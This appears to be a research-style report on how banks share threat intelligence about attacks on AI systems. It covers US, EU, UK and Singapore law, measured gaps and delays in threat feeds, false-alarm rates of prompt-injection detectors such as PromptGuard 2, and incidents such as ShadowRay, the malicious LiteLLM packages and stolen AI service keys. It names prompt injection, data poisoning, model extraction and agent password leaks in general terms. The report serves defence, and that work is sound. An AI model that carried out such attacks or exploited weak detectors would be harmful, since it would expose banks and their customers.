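Gold Eagle could still make a bank's AI safer indirectly, because every model runs on ordinary software. But banks may get little lead time. The security company Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

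### What the 2015 Act protects

K&L Gates is referring to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called "CISA 2015", which is separate from the agency CISA. The law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. Cyber threat indicators include methods of attack and security vulnerabilities, so the category is broader than the indicators in a threat feed. A defensive measure could be a rule that blocks a malicious file.

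A company that follows the Act's conditions is protected from lawsuits over sharing and from antitrust claims. According to CISA, information shared with the government is also exempt from freedom of information requests and keeps any legal privilege, and regulators cannot use it for enforcement. In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

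CISA notes that the Act covers information about AI only if it meets one of the two definitions. The hash of a malicious model file clearly qualifies. A prompt that makes an agent reveal passwords probably does too, because it is a method of defeating a security control.

It is less clear whether the Act covers model extraction. The Act excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, and someone who copies a model by querying it from an ordinary account may have done only that. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but would like Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", a common name for extracting a language model. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the gift card ring. The ring's payments are genuine and the bank approved them, so a lawyer might hesitate to call them an unauthorised attempt to harm a computer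 system.

The Act first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it through several short extensions, with brief lapses in between. The latest extension came in September 2026 and runs to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Most of those involved want a longer renewal. Peters has sponsored two bills that would extend the Act to 2035. One would also have protected companies retroactively for sharing during the first lapse. A House committee unanimously approved a similar extension. In November 2026, business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks were among them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through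 defense authorization*).

Paul chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act and has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His objection has little to do with how banks share threat indicators, but it has kept the law on short extensions.

The Act's protections end on 11 December unless Congress acts. A bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects Senator Maggie Hassan to replace Paul as chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Hassan has co-sponsored one of Peters' bills, so a long renewal seems more likely next year.

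The lapses offer a rough test of how much the protections matter. Daniel told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. This suggests established groups can rely on habit, trust and contracts for a while, but it is one person's impression, and the companies in Daniel's group had already agreed to share. Banks only beginning to report attacks on AI are more like the newcomers. A lapse may also weaken Gold Eagle, which a senior White House official described as "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

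A bank might also use an older U.S. law that protects information companies voluntarily give the government about critical infrastructure. K&L Gates suggests considering this law for Gold Eagle, but it would not help a bank that only wants to warn other banks.

### Meetings with officials and data about customers

A bank may want to meet with officials and competitors to warn them that it suspects a vendor's model, long before it has an indicator that would fit the 2015 Act. For almost two decades, companies held such talks through councils under a framework called CIPAC, which the Trump administration ended in March 2025. The Department of Homeland Security set up a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, about 15 months later.

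ANCHOR-CI has similar councils for each industry and new ones for regions. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which had made executives more willing to discuss incidents in a group. According to Smart Cities Dive, representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government after CIPAC ended. This is stronger evidence that legal protection matters than Daniel's experience with the 2015 Act. A frank conversation about a bank's weaknesses could harm the bank far more in court than a shared file hash could.

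Customer data comes under a different law, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. It protects financial institutions that share information to detect money laundering and terrorist financing, provided they register first. Many banks were unsure whether it also covered fraud. In June 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime, said in guidance that it does.

FinCEN's Section 314(b) guidance could be very useful against some attacks on AI. The Treasury Department gives examples of what banks may share, including IP addresses, groups of accounts with similar identifying details, and large transfers to newly added payees. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* adds that banks may share alerts from their monitoring systems in real time. The sender only has to suspect fraud, and needs no reason to think the recipient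 has dealt with the people involved.

Suppose Bank A suspects that 40 accounts made gift card purchases to poison its fraud model. It could send other registered banks the account holders' names, their devices and the pattern of purchases. Those banks could then look for the same people and leave their payments out of the next round of training. Bank A couldn't share any suspicious activity report it had filed with the authorities, or reveal that one existed.

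Recipients may use the information only against money laundering and the crimes behind it. Training a fraud model on this information seems defensible, but adding it to a credit model would be much harder to justify.

The protection is also less certain than it looks. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a US bank regulator, told American Banker in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the law covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud, and that no court has tested FinCEN's reading. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance. But Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, thinks the agency's legal reasoning leaves banks with fewer excuses not to take part. The Federal Reserve told the banks it supervises about the change in July in *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026).

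The table shows where an American bank could send different signs of an attack. The last column is an interpretation of the laws above, and a court might disagree with it.

| Sign | Where to send it | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious model file | FS-ISAC | The 2015 Act, while it is in force |
| Malicious prompt | FS-ISAC or CISA | Probably the 2015 Act, if the prompt defeats a security control |
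| Flaw in software that runs a model | The software's maker, VINCE or Gold Eagle | The 2015 Act, if the report meets its conditions |
| Poisoned dataset from a supplier | The supplier, FS-ISAC, CISA or MITRE | Probably the 2015 Act, if the tampering was deliberate |
| Queries that suggest model extraction | The vendor or FS-ISAC | Doubtful, if the attacker only broke the terms of service |
| Accounts that poisoned a fraud model | Banks registered under Section 314(b) | Section 314(b), on FinCEN's reading |

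### Rules in Europe, the UK and Singapore

The European Union's main law on the digital resilience of financial firms, DORA, has applied since January 2025. Article 45 lets firms exchange indicators, attack techniques, alerts and tools within trusted groups, as long as the purpose is to improve their resilience. The groups need rules that protect confidential business information and personal data and respect competition law. A firm must tell its supervisor when it joins or leaves a group.

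Article 45 has no expiry date. It allows European banks to share threat intelligence but doesn't give them immunity. A customer can still sue under data protection law, and a bank that shares too much with its competitors can still face a competition case. The article doesn't mention AI specifically, but its reference to techniques is broad enough to cover data poisoning or prompt injection.

CIISI-EU, a sharing group of this kind, began in 2020. It grew out of a board that the European Central Bank chairs, and it mainly serves central banks and the companies that run Europe's payment, clearing and settlement systems. It is well suited to sharing information about attacks that could spread through shared infrastructure. An ordinary bank that wants to report a poisoned credit model would probably use FS-ISAC or a national group instead.

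In the UK, banks share cyber intelligence through the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, which formed a partnership with FS-ISAC in 2025. British banks have no equivalent of the 2015 Act. When they share customer data to warn each other about suspected economic crime, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects them from claims for breach of confidence, but they must still comply with data protection law.

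Singapore's central bank runs COSMIC, a platform through which banks share data about suspicious customers. Banks have statutory protection if they act in good faith and with reasonable care, and this protection is clearer than in the United States because it is in the statute. COSMIC opened in 2024 with six banks and three types of risk: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons proliferation. This original scope did not cover a ring of personal accounts that buys gift cards. For cyber threats, banks in Singapore can use FS-ISAC, which has a regional centre there.

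| | Cyber threat information | Data about suspicious customers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad immunity, on short extensions | Section 314(b), with its reach over fraud untested |
| European Union | Permission under DORA, without immunity | New anti-money-laundering rules allow sharing partnerships from July 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Sharing centre, without special immunity | Protection from claims for breach of confidence |
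| Singapore | FS-ISAC's regional centre | Statutory protection, for a narrow range of crimes at first |

An international bank has to follow all of these rules at once. Morrison Foerster notes that a US bank may share with some foreign institutions under Section 314(b), but only if the sharing also complies with foreign law. A global bank might therefore be able to send file hashes to all its branches immediately, but have to keep the names of the people behind a poisoning attack in the country where it happened.

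### Why AI indicators are harder to share

Even with full legal protection, a bank may not want competitors or criminals to learn how its model works. A full report of an evasion attack would have to describe which payments the model wrongly approved, and thieves could use those details to repeat the attack if the report leaked.

The usual remedy is to describe the technique and leave out the details of the model. Bank A could report that thieves make small purchases at petrol stations before buying phones, without giving the amount that triggers its model's alarm. Other banks can look for the same sequence in their own records. This doesn't work for an attack that exploits an oddity in one model, but most other banks don't need that warning. The exception is a bank with the same vendor, which the vendor could warn without naming Bank A.

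Personal data is a harder problem, because names, phone numbers and devices may be the only link between a ring's accounts at different banks. An ordinary hash gives a phone number little protection, although some people suggest sharing hashes of these details so that banks can find matches without revealing anything else. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a powerful graphics card can hash all of them in about a second, so anyone who gets a list of these hashes can recover every phone number on it.

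Adding a secret key to the calculation keeps outsiders from doing this, but any member with the key still can. A cryptographic method called private set intersection is better because it lets two banks learn which entries they have in common and nothing about the rest. A bank could still submit millions of guesses, so the operator would have to limit how many entries each bank can submit. The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a ring that uses new phones at each bank.

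A bank that reports an attack also reveals that it was vulnerable, possibly before it has fixed the problem. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US government agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may be especially reluctant to report flaws that have no fix yet. MITRE and FS-ISAC can remove the bank's name from a report, but some AI systems are used by only a few banks. Only about 15 of the large banks in European supervisors' data used AI for credit scoring, so an anonymous report about such a model could have come from only about 15 banks. If it mentioned the vendor or the type of loan, a competitor could probably work out which bank wrote it.

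A bank would avoid some of the embarrassment by waiting to share its report until it has fixed the model, but a credit model can take months to retrain and check, and by then the attacker may have moved on to another bank. A compromise is to send an early warning under a RED label to a few trusted people at other banks, then a fuller report after the fix, though the early warning protects only those few banks.

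A bank also gets little reward for reporting first. Suppose a report costs Bank A €10,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of 100 other banks an average of €2,000. The banks as a group gain €190,000, but Bank A loses €10,000. If every bank reasons this way, none will report.

A sharing group can respond by limiting access to members that contribute. If access is worth €30,000 a year to Bank A, Bank A will pay for one report to keep it. But if the group only counts reports, Bank A can satisfy the rule with hashes copied from a public list. Small banks would also struggle, because they have fewer specialists and may find no attacks to report. MITRE's scheme has a milder incentive, since submitting an incident can lead to membership. That rewards the first report more than later ones.

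The group could instead give members credit for useful reports, judged by how many sightings other members send back. This works better for file hashes than for attacks on fraud models, which may be so rare that even an excellent warning produces no sightings for a year. Charging membership fees to pay for central analysts avoids this problem, but the analysts still need banks to tell them what happened.

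Banks that buy AI systems from outside vendors could write a duty to share into the contract. A vendor that learned of an attack on one customer's fraud model would have to warn its other customers within a set time, for example 24 hours, without naming the victim. This needs no new law and solves much of the free-riding problem, because the vendor is already responsible for the model. However, the vendor may prefer not to tell customers that its product failed, and customers would have trouble proving that it knew about the attack.

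## Measurements of how complete and timely threat feeds are

A bank needs warnings from FS-ISAC or a commercial feed to be correct and to arrive before the attack. Researchers have measured how often conventional threat feeds meet these requirements, mostly by studying lists of network addresses, website domains and file hashes. They found that most feeds miss many threats and that many warnings come days or weeks late.

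### Calculating coverage, precision and overlap

Let A be the set of all real indicators of some kind, such as every address from which someone is currently trying to guess passwords. Let F and G be the sets of indicators on two feeds. The symbol ∩ means "in both sets", ∪ means "in at least one set", and |F| is the number of indicators in F.

coverage of F = |F ∩ A| / |A|

precision of F = |F ∩ A| / |F|

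overlap of F and G = |F ∩ G| / |F ∪ G|

Suppose attackers are guessing passwords from 10,000 addresses. A feed lists 1,000 addresses, 900 of which the attackers are using. Its precision is 90% (900 of 1,000), but its coverage is 9% (900 of 10,000).

Without a complete list of attackers, researchers can rarely calculate coverage or precision exactly, but they can always calculate overlap from the two feeds.

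### How little feeds have in common

For *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of file hashes for almost eight months from December 2017. Some were public, some were commercial, and some came from an exchange that Facebook ran for other companies. The address feeds overlapped most on addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses or guess passwords, but 73% of the scanning addresses and 88% of the password-guessing addresses still appeared in only one feed. For the other four types of threat, which included malware and spam, over 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. The hash feeds also overlapped little. The largest had 944,257 entries, almost none of which appeared in any other feed. The researchers got similar results for address feeds with data from 2016.

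Expensive feeds also overlap very little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading vendors in a market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attacker groups, but their indicators for those groups overlapped by an average of only 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for network addresses and 4.0% for domains. Less than 1% of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of four large free feeds.

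Some studies divide the number of shared indicators by the size of one feed, which can give a very different figure. In one comparison covering five months of 2018, the two vendors' lists had 44 indicators in common. These made up 13% of one list and 1.3% of the other, so the lists had about 340 and 3,400 entries. The formula above gives an overlap of 44 out of roughly 3,700, or 1.2%.

Intelligence about techniques also has gaps. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) looked for techniques that only one group of attackers uses. Public catalogues listed such techniques for 6.4% of groups, and the share rose to 14.7% when the researchers added techniques named in the underlying threat reports. They conclude that a group's ATT&CK profile probably leaves out some of what the group does. A bank can still defend against a technique without knowing who is using it, but it can't rely on a group's profile as a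 complete list of what to expect.

### Why low overlap is only a clue to low coverage

If two feeds each listed nearly every attacker, their lists would mostly overlap. If the feeds contain no errors and cover the same kind of attack, their average coverage can't be higher than (1 + overlap) / 2. With an overlap of 4%, the limit is 52%. The limit is weak because each feed could in theory list a different half of all attackers.

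A stronger estimate requires also assuming that each vendor finds attackers independently and is equally likely to find any of them. The share of vendor 1's list that vendor 2 also has should then roughly equal vendor 2's coverage of all attackers. In the comparison above, vendor 2's coverage would be 13% and vendor 1's would be 1.3%. There would be about 26,000 indicators in total, and the two vendors together would have found 14% of them.

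The assumption is unlikely to hold. One vendor may have many customers in Europe and the other many in Asia, so they would see different attacks and share few indicators even if each covered its own region well. The estimate would then be too low, but it would be too high if the vendors copy from each other or both find only the most conspicuous attackers. Wrong entries also reduce the overlap, because the same mistake seldom appears in both feeds.

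Li and colleagues tested coverage more directly for scanning. They used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million internet addresses that are mostly unused. Nobody has much reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning the whole internet. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scan feeds combined listed fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only around 10%.

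Not knowing about most of these scanners may do a bank little harm, since many look for old flaws that it has already fixed. But these scanners are also among the easiest attackers to notice. Attackers who target a single bank never contact the telescope, and feeds may well be worse at listing them.

### Wrong entries and what buyers want

To look for errors, Li and colleagues made a list of addresses that nobody should block. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 included addresses belonging to popular websites, among them GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, and 33 contained at least one address that no computer could have used for a normal connection at the time. Some spam feeds may include such addresses on purpose, but they are clearly mistakes in a list of computers that tried to log in somewhere. These checks find only obvious errors, so the feeds could be much less precise than the results suggest.

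File hashes show why precision is hard to measure. Antivirus products recognised 99.9% of the files in one feed but only 12% of a sample from the largest feed, which came from Facebook's exchange. The Facebook feed may have been full of harmless files, or, as the researchers suggest, it may have contained attacks aimed at Facebook that antivirus companies had never seen. A good feed of attacks on bank AI would probably do just as badly on this test.

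One wrong IP address in a feed can affect many people, because websites and customers often share addresses. Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, studied 24 free feeds and found that blocking the listed addresses could cause a lot of collateral damage. Many of the feeds were also biased towards certain countries, so a bank that used one to flag suspicious payments could treat customers differently because of where they live.

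Buyers of paid feeds seem to worry more about false alarms than about missed attacks. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, four of them in finance. Most judged a feed by whether it wasted their analysts' time, and hardly any measured its coverage. Judging feeds this way makes sense for a small team, but a feed may produce few false alarms only because it lists very little.

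One bank in the study had a better method. After dealing with an advanced attacker, it asked four vendors what they knew and checked their answers against its own evidence. One vendor had nothing and another was "totally wrong". The bank repeated the exercise a few times and kept the two vendors that had been right.

### How late the warnings arrive

Delay is hard to measure because researchers seldom know when an attack began. Most compare a feed with another source that is likely to record attacks early. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* by creating a suspicious file themselves.

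Researchers submitted a harmless program to 30 security vendors. Each time it ran, the program recorded details of the computer, such as its memory and manufacturer, and contacted a web address containing a code for those details. It also produced a new copy of itself with the code inside. If a vendor passed that copy on, the program added another code when it ran on the next computer, so the researchers could follow the file from one company to another.

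Twenty vendors ran the program and five shared it. The first runs typically came within five minutes, but other companies were still starting to run it up to four weeks later. In one case, several other organisations had the file ten minutes after the upload. The web address the file used was suspended a day later, but a service that blocks dangerous addresses took ten days to add it to its list.

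| What the researchers measured | Starting point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scan feeds (Li and colleagues) | The telescope first saw the address | Median of one to three days for most feeds, almost nine for the slowest |
| File-hash feeds (Li and colleagues) | Someone first uploaded the file to VirusTotal | Median of zero for three feeds, but over four years for a quarter of the entries in another |
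| Free address feeds (Griffioen and colleagues) | The address became active | At least 20 days for most indicators |
| Two expensive vendors (Bouwman and colleagues) | The other vendor listed the indicator | More than a month on average |
| Blocking of a planted file's web addresses (Galloway and colleagues) | The researchers submitted the file | One hour to ten days |

The month-long delay between the expensive vendors is based on only 44 shared indicators. It excludes indicators that only one vendor found, so it doesn't show how quickly either vendor finds most attacks. The paid vendors were also no faster than the free feeds on the indicators they shared, but there were only 13 of these.

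Some entries in a feed can give useful warning even when the average entry is late. In two of the scan feeds, more than 10% of the entries appeared before the telescope had detected the address. But if a thief uses an address for a week and a feed lists it after 20 days, the entry comes too late to protect anyone.

### What happened when thousands of volunteers shared

If each feed covers only a small part of the threat, pooling many people's observations seems an obvious solution. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried this in March 2020. It gained more than 4,000 members in three months and published a free list of malicious domains. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the group and tracked the list for *Helping hands* (2022).

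Of the 738 people in the group for sharing machine-readable indicators, only 47 submitted any, and ten of those 47 made 90% of the contributions. Security companies supplied most of the final list.

Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted through the group reached the coalition's list. The coalition normally accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten of the scanners on VirusTotal had already flagged it. Volunteers were supposed to review domains with four to nine detections, but probably couldn't keep up.

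This strict rule kept false positives low. The researchers visited 250 newly listed domains and found only three legitimate websites, though 71% of the domains were already unreachable. But the rule also excluded new scams that the scanners could not yet detect. By July 2020, 46,832 domains had appeared on the list, and 2.6% of them contained a word related to the pandemic, slightly fewer than contained the word "whatsapp".

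The list's coverage depends heavily on how many scanners must flag a domain for it to count as malicious. The researchers found 610 pandemic-related domains that at least ten scanners had flagged, and the list included 535 of them, or 88%. At least four scanners had flagged about 6,400 pandemic-related domains. The list contained only 1,229 pandemic-related domains in total, so it covered at most 19% of this larger set.

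Ten detections may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because several vendors that share data may be repeating one original judgment. Galloway and colleagues found that five of nine antivirus companies in their study took files from threat intelligence platforms.

Despite these problems, the coalition provided some early warnings. Existing defences had acted on 58.4% of all the domains before the coalition listed them, but on only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. The coalition was therefore most useful against new threats, even though its own rule kept many of them off the list. A group that shares signs of attacks on AI could easily make the same mistake. If it waited for conventional antivirus products to confirm a malicious prompt, it might never publish one.

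### How false alarms add up

In the earlier fraud example, a detector's precision was only about 8% because attacks were so rare. They could be rarer still among all the requests that a bank's models receive. Suppose there are 10,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones. If N is the number of requests, m the number of malicious ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

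precision = d·m / (d·m + f·(N − m))

The last column of the table assumes that an analyst needs five minutes for each alert and works eight hours a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Attacks caught | Precision | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 90 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 90 | 47% | 2 |

Current prompt-injection detectors fall far short of the performance in the bottom row. At the rates Fomin measured for Meta's PromptGuard 2, the bank would get about 40,000 false alerts a day and catch 37 attacks, a precision of less than 0.1%. Real customers' messages may be easier or harder to classify than the test prompts, but the detector would have to perform hundreds of times better to be useful on its own.

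Showing that a detector is good enough also requires a large test. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, the bank would have to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless requests without any false alarms. A few thousand old messages may be enough to reveal a bad detector, but they are too few to confirm a rate this low.

A bank can reduce false alerts by adding a second check, so that it raises an alert only if a suspicious prompt is followed by an unusual action, such as an agent opening a file it doesn't normally need. If such an action follows 90% of the detected attacks but only 1% of the false alarms, the 0.1% detector would produce about 100 false alerts and 81 real ones, raising its precision from 0.9% to 45%. The improvement would be smaller if the same harmless requests tended to fail both checks. For instance, a customer with a complicated complaint might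 write a strange message and also need the agent to open an unusual file.

### Forecasting which software flaws attackers will use

Threat feeds mostly list attacks that have already begun, whereas the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. People can check these forecasts afterwards. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, updates the scores daily and publishes them for free.

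The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that a software flaw will be attacked in the next 30 days. It covers flaws with a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability. A machine-learning model calculates each score from facts about the flaw, such as its age, the company that makes the software, and whether anyone has published code for exploiting it. The model is trained on past attacks recorded by security companies' sensors. After the 30 days, FIRST, the organization that runs EPSS, can compare the scores with the attacks the sensors recorded. If the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 flaws with a score of 10% should have been attacked.

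FIRST published a test of version 3 that used the scores from 1 October 2023. The test covered about 139,000 flaws, and attackers exploited 3,852 of them in the following 30 days. The table compares two ways of choosing which flaws to fix. CVSS, the usual severity score, runs from 0 to 10 and measures how serious a flaw is, not how likely an attack is.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Coverage of attacked flaws | Precision |
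|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

EPSS found three-quarters as many of the attacked flaws with less than a twentieth of the work, but it still missed more than a third of the attacked flaws. It did far better than most of the feeds above, though the comparison is a little unfair because EPSS starts from a complete list of known flaws. These figures describe an older model, since FIRST introduced version 4 in March 2025.

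The test also depends on the sensors, which can miss attacks that nobody has written a detection rule for and which record attempts whether or not they succeed. An EPSS score estimates the chance of an attack somewhere in the world, so a bank still has to consider whether it uses the software and whether an attacker could reach it. EPSS also gives no warning of flaws that attackers exploit before anyone publishes them.

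EPSS is useful for the ordinary software around a bank's AI models, such as the server that runs them or the library that loads their files. It doesn't cover a poisoned dataset or a fraud ring that learns which payments a model accepts, because neither has a CVE number. A similar system for those attacks would need thousands of recorded examples to learn from, but the public catalogues have only a few dozen incidents.

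### Feeds of AI-specific indicators

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of coverage, precision or delay for a feed of AI-specific indicators, such as malicious prompts or poisoned models. Research is limited even for conventional threats. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) notes that few empirical studies examine the threat data organisations share, and *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term knowledge of attackers and their victims as fragmented.

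Feeds that cover attacks on AI will probably also have low overlap, because different organisations see different attacks. A model developer sees prompts from many customers but not the payments that a bank's fraud model scores, while a bank sees only its own prompts and payments. A list of exact malicious prompts is likely to cover an even smaller share of attacks than a list of addresses, since an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds.

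Malicious model files may be an exception. Many people download models from the same few public libraries, so a library that scans every upload could cover most of the files that banks might download from it. Its coverage would depend mainly on how good its scanner is. Its scans would miss a file that an attacker sends directly to one bank's vendor.

The finding that feeds list fewer than 2% of internet scanners shouldn't be used as an estimate for attacks on AI models, because scanning is a very different activity. The arithmetic of false alarms does carry over, since it applies to any detector. Delays of days or weeks also seem likely, at least where people have to confirm an attack before they share it. These delays would matter less for a poisoned model that stays online for months than for stolen cards.

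Researchers could measure some of this with Galloway and colleagues' method. They could upload a harmless but suspicious-looking model to a public library, with the library's permission, and record which feeds listed it and when. Prompts would be harder to track, because a prompt doesn't send a signal back when a vendor reads it.

A bank can also test a feed against its own experience, as Li and colleagues suggest for conventional threats. Suppose a bank confirms 40 attacks on its AI systems in a year, and a feed had listed signs of six of them before they reached the bank and of four more afterwards. The feed covered 25% of the attacks that the bank noticed, but it gave a potentially useful warning of only 15%.

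## Recorded attacks and the warnings that came before them

A bank can test a threat feed against the attacks it has suffered, but few banks know of enough attacks on their AI to learn much this way. A rougher test is to compare the date of each publicly reported attack with the date of the first warning. In the cases below, warnings about a technique often came years before the attack. Warnings that named a particular server or stolen key came a few days before it at best, and sometimes after it. None of the public reports names a bank that lost money, although attackers reached companies that supply financial firms.

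### ShadowRay and the attacks on AI computing clusters

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many computers. By default, anyone who can reach its control panel can run commands on those computers without a password. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, regards this as a design choice because it expects customers to run Ray on a closed network.

The security company Bishop Fox (2023) told Anyscale about the missing password check on 28 August 2023. Oligo Security, which uncovered the attack campaign and named it ShadowRay, found signs of it dating back to 5 September, eight days after Bishop Fox's warning. The flaw's public record, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), appeared on 28 November, 12 weeks after the first sign of an attack.

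The warning may still have come in time for many victims. The first cryptocurrency miner that Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024, 12 weeks after the public record. The lead time is therefore minus 12 weeks if measured to the first intrusion, but plus 12 weeks if measured to the first sign of mining.

The advice was also easy to follow. Bishop Fox told users to keep Ray's network services off the internet and local networks. But Anyscale disputed the reported flaw, and many scanning tools skip disputed vulnerabilities. Oligo spoke to industry experts who had never heard of the flaw. The people who set up Ray are often AI specialists who don't read security advisories, so a bank's security team could have received the warning without knowing that a colleague was running Ray.

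Attackers could read the warnings too. In November 2023, another company, Protect AI, published a ready-made attack on Ray for Metasploit, a toolkit that both security testers and criminals use.

Most of the compromised clusters that Oligo identified were running cryptocurrency miners or giving attackers remote control. The machines also held database passwords, keys for OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, and Hugging Face keys that would let a thief replace a company's published models. Oligo showed that the attackers could reach these secrets, but not that they used all of them. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors and names no banks.

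Oligo's report included addresses and domains that other companies could block. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* dates the report to 26 March 2024, more than six months after the first sign of attack. All 59 scanners on VirusTotal missed one of the attackers' scripts, so a group that required ten detections before sharing a threat, as the COVID-19 coalition did, would not have shared it.

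Different attackers later exploited the same flaw. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a campaign they found in November 2025. It may have begun in September 2024, when the warning had been public for at least nine months. Despite the warning, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000, though some of these were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

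The second campaign also shows how quickly indicators expire. The attackers kept their malicious code in a GitLab account until GitLab removed it on 5 November. They had a new repository on GitHub by 10 November. GitHub removed that one a week later, and they replaced it the same day. A bank that blocked each repository would have needed a new rule every few days, while Bishop Fox's advice from 2023 still worked.

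Monitoring for heavy computer use might not have caught the attackers either. They used only about 60% of the processors and hid their use of the graphics chips from Ray's display, which showed 0%.

### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that connects a company's software to language models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes.

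No sharing arrangement described so far could have warned a bank within 40 minutes. Even the quicker route in the invented example of Bank A and Bank B took 24 hours.

But there had been earlier signs. Five days before, the same criminal group, TeamPCP, had compromised Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used, and the LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in that way. Security Affairs' *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* reports that the malicious code also used a domain, file names and encryption methods from the group's earlier attacks, including one about a day before on KICS, another security tool.

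A bank that had already blocked the old domain would have stopped the attackers from sending further commands, but it would still have lost its keys, because the code sent them to the new address. Indicators can give about this much protection against a group that reuses some of its equipment. LiteLLM added the old domain to its own list of indicators on 26 March, two days after the attack.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, did not need a warning. The image fixes the exact version of each package it depends on, so it did not pick up the malicious packages.

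Warnings issued after the attack were still useful, because a stolen key works only until its owner cancels it. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued an advisory the day after the attack, and Abu Dhabi's financial centre posted it for the firms there. A firm that read it on 25 March could have replaced its keys that afternoon.

Other firms may have learned of their exposure much later. In August, CloudSEK (2026), a security company that sells monitoring for such exposure, said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that the attack might have affected, including some in banking and financial services. Willing (2026) points out in *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* that stolen keys can leave a company exposed long after the malicious package is gone.

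TeamPCP continued its attacks, and in May FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, sent them a *Cyber Alert* about an incident at GitHub. It warned that TeamPCP compromises legitimate software packages to steal passwords and keys, a method that would probably remain in use longer than any of the group's domains.

### Stolen access to AI services

An attacker with a company's key to an AI service can use the service at the company's expense and may be able to reach the company's data. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 working Hugging Face keys in public code. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported that criminals had used stolen cloud passwords to get into hosted language models, and calculated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group that had used customers' stolen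 keys to produce harmful content with its Azure OpenAI service.

Lasso's warning was specific enough to act on, since any company could search its own code for keys. The theft is fairly easy to notice if someone checks the bill, but a careful thief could stay below the usual level of spending, much as the second group of Ray attackers limited their processor use.

The case closest to banks involved a chatbot's connections to other systems. Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft, connects to its customers' sales databases and email. Attackers stole the digital tokens for these connections and, according to Google, began using them to copy data on 8 August 2025. Salesloft published its first public notice 12 days later, on 20 August.

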